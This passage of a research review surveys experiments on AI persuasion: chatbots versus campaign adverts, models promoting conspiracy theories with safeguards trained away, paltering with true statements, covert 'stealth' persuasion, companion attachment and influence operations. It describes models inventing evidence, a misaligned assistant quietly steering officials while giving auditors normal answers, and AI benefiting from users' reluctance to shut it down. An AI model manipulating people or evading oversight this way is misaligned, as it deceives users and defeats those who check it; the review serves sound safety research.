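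The experiment may overstate the gain from the second stage. No group read texts by the original Llama model, so the gain is measured against a model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites. If that training made the model less persuasive, training on good arguments may partly have reversed the loss. GPT-4 also did no better than the neutral texts on average, which contradicts most other research, and a supplementary analysis in the same paper puts GPT-4 ahead at every starting attitude tested. The *Science* study, with far more participants, found no clear benefit from training on persuasive examples.

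The first stage is more informative because a small research team needed only one round of training on public web pages to remove a model's remaining refusals to write persuasive texts. A group with little money can therefore obtain a model that will write such texts, tell it to emphasise facts, and get much of the effect that the *Science* study measured. Such a group would find it harder to get people to talk to its chatbot for nine minutes.

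### Newer models and campaign adverts

A more persuasive model matters more if it outperforms what campaigns already use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with real campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The first of its two experiments, in August 2025, involved 12,988 Americans and four chatbots. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The campaign video raised support for this by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

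The second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is less reliable. A technical fault replaced the advert with a blank screen, so the researchers used the effect of 9.7 points from their own earlier study. They adjusted it to 5.9 to account for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots averaged 13.6 points, a lead of 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it.

People again spent more time with the chatbots than with the adverts, and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. The results show that a conversation persuades more than a short film, but a campaign would still have to compare the cost of reaching people with each.

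In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 6,157 people, with the models always arguing against the person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded the most people (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error are wide when both issues are combined, but on the minimum wage alone Claude clearly led Grok, by 16.7 points to 10.7. The order was similar in August, when an earlier Claude model came first and Grok was at or near the bottom.

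Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that an older Claude model was no more persuasive than humans in their earlier study, which supports growth over about a year. Their two experiments can't establish further growth between August and November, because the participants and the direction of the arguments differed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also report that recent reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier generations, but the listeners in their new tests were mainly other language models.

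The best instructions also depended on the model. Chen and colleagues reused the fact-heavy instructions from the *Science* study, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. To find out why, they had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. With the plain instructions, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to do something outside the chat, such as signing a petition or calling a representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals, while explicit sources and numbers made almost no difference.

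The appeals may not have caused the changes, because a model might urge people to act once they already seem convinced. But the result weakens the idea that AI persuasion in general works by supplying more facts. It also means that a safety test with one fixed set of instructions can badly underestimate how persuasive a model is. Testing GPT-5 with only the fact-heavy instructions would have shown about half the effect that the plain ones produced.

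### Why low scores can mislead

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often test a model's persuasive skill on other models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine published methods on the same 15 models to check whether such tests agree. In one test, a model tries to talk its partner into donating money. In a second, it has to get its partner to say a codeword without noticing. A third measures how often it convinces its partner of a false claim.

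Seven models came first on at least one test. The rankings produced by the eight reliable methods had an average correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the five most advanced models, whose ranking matters most for safety, the average correlation was zero. The smallest models were poor persuaders on most tests.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused to play the codeword game, and the researchers scored each refusal as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused outright, but when it was supposed to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the typical model. It may have argued mainly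 for the more believable claims, which would inflate its success rate.

The scores therefore reflect both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to do so. A low score is reassuring if people use the model as released, but much less so if an attacker can remove the refusals, because the ability may still be there. General competence also affects the scores. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an earlier large study with human participants, in which the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a model stayed on topic and wrote coherently.

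In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models try to persuade a simulated person, regardless of whether that person changes their mind. The topics include conspiracy theories, controversial issues and plainly harmful acts. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues' summary, models often try to persuade people on harmful topics the models would refuse to help with directly. A filter that blocks requests for dangerous instructions may therefore miss a request to talk somebody into something dangerous.

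Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, measures an AI's tendency to manipulate human participants and its success in doing so. It covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and tracks participants' beliefs and the decisions they make when something real is at stake.

### Promoting and refuting conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking to a chatbot could lastingly weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) followed up with the clearest human experiments on harmful persuasion, testing whether the same method could also strengthen those beliefs.

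Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. The table shows the change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
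| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Without the accuracy instruction, models promoted the theories about as well as they refuted them. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

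The three newer models in the table moved beliefs further than GPT-4o did. The samples were separate and the instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is some of the better evidence that AI's persuasive power is still growing. Again, the model that made more false claims was not more persuasive. When the models argued for the theories, 89% of Gemini's claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, but Claude raised belief more.

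People also rated the misleading models' arguments as stronger, and their information as newer, than those of the truthful models. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. People who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. If frequent use makes people more resistant, the public may become harder to persuade as it gains experience. But it is equally possible that sceptical people stay sceptical however much they use AI.

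The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and that increase could have been due to chance.

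Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. The posts were imaginary, but the result fits the petition experiments, in which changing people's opinions and getting them to act seemed largely separate. It may be harder for a campaign to get its targets to spread a falsehood than to get them to believe it. This protection is missing when people act in private, as when an official approves a request from an AI adviser and doesn't have to defend the reasons to friends.

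### Three things that limited the harm

Instructing GPT-4o to persuade people with only truthful arguments reduced its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its success at refuting them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory at all, often because it gathered accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

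In the remaining conversations, the model kept 64% of its usual effect even though few of its claims were false. It chose suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something untrue. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. It resembles the selective testing in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, except that a chatbot user doesn't know how the model chose its evidence. Paltering would defeat a safety system that checks each sentence separately, because every sentence could pass.

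Refusals worked even better, but only in one model. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in 21% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and usually argued against it. People who talked to it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. Standard GPT-4o was just as willing as the version without safeguards. Developers can therefore prevent this kind of misuse, at least by ordinary customers, but most had not done so when the researchers ran the tests.

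Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, a second AI told people that the first AI had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The confidence of the participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft dropped to 10%.

These corrections were given under very favorable conditions. They came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and people stayed to read them because they were in a study. Outside a study, someone would have to discover the deception before anyone could correct it.

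### When the misaligned actor controls the model

Other defences try to prepare the listener instead of changing the model. The simplest is Orchinik and Rand's short warning, which removed about half of the persuasive effect, although the average reduction was only about two points on the 100-point scale. They showed the warning just before the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether it would still work after people had seen it many times. They also point out that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

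Labels that identify a speaker as AI give people less information than this warning does. The American voters who talked to chatbots about Harris and Trump knew they were talking to AI, and their views still shifted. A label alone therefore leaves a measurable effect, but the study had no unlabelled group, so it can't show whether labelling reduced that effect. Adding detail to a label may not help much, since Orchinik and Rand's warning worked about as well when it didn't name the side the model would take.

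Most of these defences depend on somebody wanting them to work, and three kinds of misaligned actor differ in what they can switch off. A customer who rents a commercial model controls only its instructions, while a group with an open-weight model controls everything about it. The third actor is a misaligned model, whose developer may believe that the safeguards are working. The table applies the experimental results to each case. Its entries are inferences, because no experiment has tested these defences against an actor determined to defeat them.

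| Defence | Hostile customer of a commercial model | Hostile group with an open-weight model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Work if the developer has trained them well | The group can train them away | May fail without anyone noticing |
| Instruction to be accurate | Works if the developer adds it and the customer cannot override it | The group leaves it out | The model may ignore it or palter |
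| Warning to the listener | Works if someone else delivers it | Works if someone else delivers it | Works if people stay alert to a familiar assistant |
| Correction | Works if it comes in time | Works if it comes in time | May never reach someone whose news the model filters |
| Second AI that advises the listener | Works if the listener has one | Works if the listener has one | Works if the second AI does not share the first one's aims |

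When a group has its own model, the only defences left are on the listener's side. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, even an AI adviser much weaker than the manipulating model gave useful protection. But the people most at risk may be the least likely to use such an adviser, because someone who has found a chatbot that agrees with them has little reason to install another that disagrees.

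Commercial safeguards still have some value after a capable open-weight model becomes available. They force a hostile group to use whatever it can download, and they let a company notice and ban customers who run persuasion campaigns. Their value depends on how much less persuasive open-weight models are than commercial ones. The *Science* study suggests that the difference can be small, since a model's size adds little to its persuasiveness and anyone can give a model good instructions.

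A misaligned assistant in a trusted position is harder to defend against. Orchinik and Rand's participants had to stay wary for only one short conversation, but an official who uses an assistant all day can't be that wary of every answer. If the official discounts all of its advice, most of what is lost will be good advice, because a misaligned model would best keep its influence by being right nearly all the time. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, warnings made people somewhat less likely to follow an honest assistant. No experiment has yet measured how well a warning protects people from an assistant that has advised them reliably for months.

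## Field experiments and long-term use

In a field experiment, researchers randomise who gets a message in the course of ordinary life, so the results include people who ignore it. Political scientists have tested human campaigns this way for decades, and most have had little effect.

In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as doorstep visits and phone calls, in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 randomised experiments on political adverts. The effects were small whatever the message, sender or audience, even though everyone in the test groups saw the adverts. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. An AI campaign that has almost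 no effect in the field may therefore be doing no worse than a human one.

### Reaching people and convincing them

Chen and colleagues' framework separates receiving a message from accepting it. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on them. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 12 points on a 100-point scale, but only 2% of a city's voters talk to it. The average effect across all the city's voters is 0.24 points. A television advert that reaches 60% of voters and moves them by half a point has a slightly larger average effect, 0.3 points, even though the chatbot is far more persuasive to each person it reaches.

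The framework also shows why AI saves a campaign less money than one might expect. AI can hold a million conversations for very little money, but the campaign still has to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Simon thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

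It can be very hard to get people's attention without paying them. In one 2026 campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, according to Tadepalli, who cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If everyone who replied had shifted by the 13 or so points that AI achieves in the laboratory, the average shift among everyone texted would have been about 0.2 points.

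### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

A chatbot company might be able to get round this problem because its users keep coming back. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting obvious claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether subtler persuasion would work.

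The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants received a chatbot built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice and a phone app. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

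In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the user's view of universal basic income |

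Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences for or against the policy where they fit naturally, at most once per conversation, and otherwise not to mention it. A second AI model checked for additions that seemed forced, and the platform deleted any of these that came in a reply's last paragraph. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

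After eight weeks, the stealth group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. For one question, about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the researchers treated the answers as votes in an imaginary referendum. The chatbot's side gained 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation.

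The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its margin of error runs from just under 0 to 0.069, and it is statistically significant only because Velez and colleagues had committed in advance to testing for movement in one direction. Seven weekly surveys, each with one question about basic income, showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign that an effect was building.

Velez and colleagues expected the chatbot to mention basic income to almost everyone in the stealth group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and some suggested questions about money and the economy, which created more openings. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

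The chatbot would have had even fewer chances with most other political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. Political conversations also seem to be rare on commercial chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. At that rate, 100 million conversations would still include about 10,000 such requests.

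### Why low exposure is only part of the explanation

It is tempting to blame the whole result on exposure, but a short calculation rules that out.

1. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% who encountered the subject partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its side.)
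2. Assume that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone who never had such a conversation. The whole effect then comes from the 51%. If *e* is the average effect on them, 0.034 = 0.51 × *e*, so *e* is about 0.067. Velez and colleagues get 0.068 from the unrounded figures.
3. If these people had moved as far as those in the open conversation, *e* would have been 0.36. The overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, which is more than five times the effect they found.

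Low exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the chatbot's weaker effect on the people it did reach explains a factor of about five. The margin of error for that effect runs from 0 to 0.136, so even its upper end is far below 0.36.

One likely reason is that the chatbot said less about basic income, typically 54 words in a stealth conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Another is that the effects had time to fade. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many people in the stealth group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among those who had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on people it reached was 0.14 standard deviations. These people differ from the rest in what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.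 If we take it at face value, fading explains another factor of two, which leaves a factor of about two and a half for the brevity of the arguments and everything else.

More persuasive conversations did not clearly increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The difference was only about one short passage in eight weeks, so the comparison can't show what daily repetition would do.

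A hidden instruction worked better when people were already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave participants an incentive to talk to the chatbot about social media. It secretly argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. Attitudes in the first group were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than in the second. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and indistinguishable from zero after nine.

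The eight-week experiment is therefore good evidence that a company's hidden influence on the public's politics is currently weak. It is barely relevant to a misaligned assistant that advises an official, because the official raises the important subjects unprompted.

### What the users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 for each). But they trusted it about as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. Since the researchers were paying them to use it, the experiment can't show how many real customers would have left.

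The openly persuasive chat aroused far more suspicion. Its users were 1.55 standard deviations more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, yet it persuaded them much more. Noticing an attempt at persuasion is evidently a weak defence within a single conversation. It may help more afterwards, if users stop using the assistant or tell a journalist.

Velez and colleagues argue that to have a larger effect, a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make its campaign easier to detect. The product might also become less appealing. The researchers generated new replies to 437 opening messages from real stealth conversations, using the openly persuasive instruction. An automated model of user preferences rated the new replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the stealth replies.

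As Velez and colleagues suggest, outside auditors could also send a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and check whether the answers become more political. This should work well for detecting an instruction that applies to every user. It would be much less useful if a company or a misaligned model misled only a few chosen officials and gave everyone else, including auditors, normal answers.

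### What the eight-week study leaves open

Parts of the design made persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. Attitudes to basic income should be easy to change, and the payments and added economics features created more opportunities to persuade people. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other parts of the study's design limited how persuasive the chatbot could be. The researchers changed only its instructions, and kept those restrained, but a company could also train its model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks when the hidden persuasion began, and the consent form had told them they might see persuasive material. The sample was also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand of those who received an email enrolled, and the final participants were more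 Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general.

The chatbot also argued against each user's view, so in a real referendum its effects on supporters and opponents would partly have cancelled out. A company that wanted a particular result would push everyone the same way. People who had opposed basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, while supporters moved only 0.022 away from it. That may be because the chatbot could more easily work in arguments for the policy than against it.

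Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may not be able to persuade people covertly as much as many fear, and that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. But they caution that even a small effect could matter in a close election. If 30% of voters in a referendum used a chatbot that raised their support for Yes by one percentage point, the Yes vote would rise by 0.3 points and its margin over No by 0.6.

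### A forum where people ask for counterarguments

Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly entered GPT-4o into these discussions through anonymous accounts. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of the forum's real users. OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate arguments the same model had written in the style of the forum, and it scored only at about the 78th percentile.

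The forum's users had not consented to an experiment, and the accounts used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People who believed they were talking to a fellow victim or a counsellor could have revealed things they would not knowingly have told a machine. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

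Linch argues that the study's lack of ethics makes it more realistic, since anyone who uses AI for a takeover will probably lie too. That is a fair point about the invented identities, which a properly run experiment would not allow. But a percentile only ranks persuaders against each other, so an account in the top 2% may still fail to persuade most of the people it replies to. The study was also scrapped, so it never got the scrutiny that a published one does.

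The result is also easy to reconcile with the eight-week experiment. Unlike the stealth chatbot's users, the forum's users had chosen the subject and wanted to hear the other side. They were also unpaid, which is some evidence that AI's success in the laboratory doesn't depend on paying people to listen. But few places online have so many people asking for counterarguments.

AI can also argue by telephone, which campaigns and fraudsters both use. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, describes a study in *PNAS* in which AI callers discussed defence spending or aid to the poor with about 4,300 American adults. The study mainly compared the persuasiveness of male and female voices and found no overall difference. Women tended to be more open than men to changing their minds, and people changed their views more on defence than on aid. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers'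 own summary, adds that female-sounding callers, but not male-sounding ones, did worse when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes.

So an attacker who can give an AI any voice would gain little on average from choosing it carefully. But the study covers only acceptance. Its participants had signed up through a survey company, and the results don't represent people who never answer unknown numbers.

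### A month with a friendly machine

The stealth chatbot was mainly a tool, but many people also talk to AI for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of doing so regularly. The researchers, from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

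The researchers made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal activity directly and gives finer control than written instructions. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold ones stayed formal. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

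At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. People were also sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended than when those with the cold ones did, by an average of 6 points over the month, and this difference grew over time. When the study finished, participants could take a little extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to a chatbot only once, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random.

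Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. There was one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) compares the pattern to addiction. Kirk and colleagues are more careful, because addicts typically carry on despite serious harm, and the warm versions had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health. They think heavy use may do more to crowd out healthier activities.

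Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, and the most effusive version put people off. Commercial models have become steadily warmer since 2023, and the typical 2025 model was more than halfway from neutral to the level that produced the most attachment.

Using a warm version of the model for a month raised people's belief that AI is really conscious and has feelings by about 5 points compared with using a cold version. A single conversation made no detectable difference. Nobody had told the model to argue that AI is conscious, though its talk of its own feelings and experiences presumably helped. The change resembles, on a much smaller scale, how Lemoine came to believe at Google that a chatbot was sentient. A misaligned system could benefit from such a change, because people who think an AI has feelings may be more reluctant to shut it down.

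### Personal knowledge and repeated contact

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend but had little effect on most other outcomes. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. In it, 992 people asked a model for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

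With all three versions, people felt closer to the model each day and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation did not make them feel closer. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the third. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a machine that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But the version with memory had nothing stored on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise may explain the difference.

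The study also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. Participants used the AI to help them propose new uses for a household object, and believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Personalisation did not make them accept more of the AI's impossible ideas. People who had used the version with memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible ideas, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and could be due to chance.

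Because every participant used the AI for five days, the study can't fully separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of getting used to the study. Still, its results agree with those of Kirk and colleagues and with the small effect of personal data in the *Science* study. These findings count somewhat against Amodei's fear of an assistant that knows its users well, though neither trial lasted longer than four weeks.

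### Whether companions could supply the missing exposure

Companion AI might solve the problem that made the stealth chatbot fail. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, mostly with general-purpose assistants. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that people form a relationship with a chatbot after about a week of regular use. A companion can also bring up a subject without an obvious opening, as friends do.

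The effect on mass opinion would still be small. If a company had its AI hold one open conversation about basic income with each of the 4% who use AI for companionship every day, and moved them by the 21 points in Velez and colleagues' experiment, national support would shift by about 0.8 points. That is close to the one-point estimate for eight weeks of hints to a chatbot's users. The company could repeat the conversation before the effect faded, but users might soon tire of a companion that kept returning to basic income.

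Trust may make people easier to persuade, though the evidence is thin. In the eight-week experiment, people who had trusted the chatbot from the start moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be chance. Companion chatbots also lose users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer it, so the true proportion could be quite different.

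None of the experiments covered here studied people in a long relationship with an AI that had a hidden aim. The AI companions in the attachment trials weren't trying to persuade anyone, and few participants in the persuasion experiments had reason to be attached to the AI.

Companions may be better suited to influencing personal decisions than political opinions. Money, secrets, trouble at work and doubts about a colleague are more natural subjects for an intimate conversation than basic income. An extremist group or a misaligned AI that wants helpers also needs far fewer people than a political campaign does. In a country with 50 million adults, 4% is two million people. If a companion could talk one in 10,000 of them into something serious, that would be 200 helpers. That rate is invented, and the true one might be far lower, but an average effect close to zero would not rule it out.

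Long use might also weaken a safeguard, because people who stop confiding in friends are less likely to be warned by them about a bad plan. After five days of asking AI for advice, participants in two of Akbulut and colleagues' three groups had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people, although this may be because lonely people are more likely to keep using a companion.

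## What has been observed in elections, influence operations and fraud

Tadepalli argues that every political campaign and spy agency in the world can now use models that out-persuade experts, yet there is no sign that these models are changing minds on a large scale. Campaigns, spy agencies and criminals don't need an ethics committee's approval to use persuasive AI, so if it works as well as the laboratory results suggest, they should already be getting visible results. The argument covers politics and social media but not other possibilities, such as an AI that manipulates what a platform recommends.

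Simon, who thinks getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle than persuading them, reaches a similar view and expects good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking, to face the same obstacle.

The strength of this argument depends on how visible successful persuasion would be, which differs greatly between a national election and a private conversation with one official.

### The 2026 midterm elections

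American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the November 2026 midterms, according to figures that Tadepalli cites. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily, and the campaigns acknowledged that the adverts weren't very effective.

AI makes an advert's pictures or voices cheaper to produce, but viewers still can't raise objections and get answers. Adverts had small effects long before AI, so the midterm spending is weak evidence of how persuasive AI is in conversation, where it does best.

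A few campaigns had chatbots hold text conversations with voters. In one, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, but 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million voters would bring 17,000 replies, and 1,700 to 3,400 people would stay for at least an hour. An hour is about four times as long as a typical conversation in the contests with debaters.

Tadepalli finds the polls the most convincing evidence that AI messages did not change many minds. If they had, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they used AI adverts most. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

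This is good evidence against a huge effect, but a poor test for anything smaller. Polls taken in October would already have counted voters persuaded in September. Persuasion would have made the result differ from the polls only if it happened in the last few days or among people the pollsters missed. Polls also go wrong by several points for ordinary reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts.

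An election result could reveal little about a chatbot's influence, as a rough calculation shows. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, talking with a chatbot changed the voting intention of about one American in 25. Suppose a campaign's chatbot does equally well with each opposing voter it talks to, those voters make up half the electorate, and the effect lasts until election day.

- If the chatbot talks to every opposing voter, 2% of the electorate switches sides. The margin between the parties changes by four points, about the size of the polling error.
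- If it talks only to the 1.7% who reply to a text, the margin changes by about 0.07 points.

So even a chatbot that worked as well as it does in the laboratory would have had no detectable effect on the results. The midterms confirm that campaigns struggle to get people to talk to their chatbots, but they provide almost no evidence about how persuasive the chatbots are to the people who do.

Campaigns may also have used AI less visibly, to draft speeches or choose which messages to run. If both parties did so about equally well, the effects would mostly have cancelled out.

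### How far influence operations spread

OpenAI regularly reports on covert influence operations that it has found among ChatGPT's users. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo is now OpenAI's principal investigator for such cases.

| Category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond it | Chinese posts falsely claiming that ChatGPT user data had leaked (2026) |
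| 2 | Several platforms, but no real audience | Social media comments by an Iranian operation (2026) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts supplied to accounts around the Russian network Rybar (2026) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Chinese articles in Latin American news outlets (2025) |
| 5 | Prominent people amplify the message | A Russian front organisation in Latin America (2026) |
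| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | – |

The scale mainly measures exposure, so an operation can reach Category 4 without changing anyone's mind. One that persuaded a single minister in private would score very low.

Tadepalli calls these operations "hilariously ineffective" and cites the first set of ratings, in which none of the five operations scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

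Some later operations did better. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that got Spanish-language articles critical of the United States into news outlets in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) rates two more operations at the low end of Category 4. One wrote for African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists.

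All three operations reached Category 4 by placing articles in news outlets, as propagandists did long before AI, so these higher ratings don't show that AI propaganda became more persuasive. The Chinese operation probably paid for some of its coverage, since one article carried a "sponsored" label and the operator asked ChatGPT to translate references to a news organisation's receipts.

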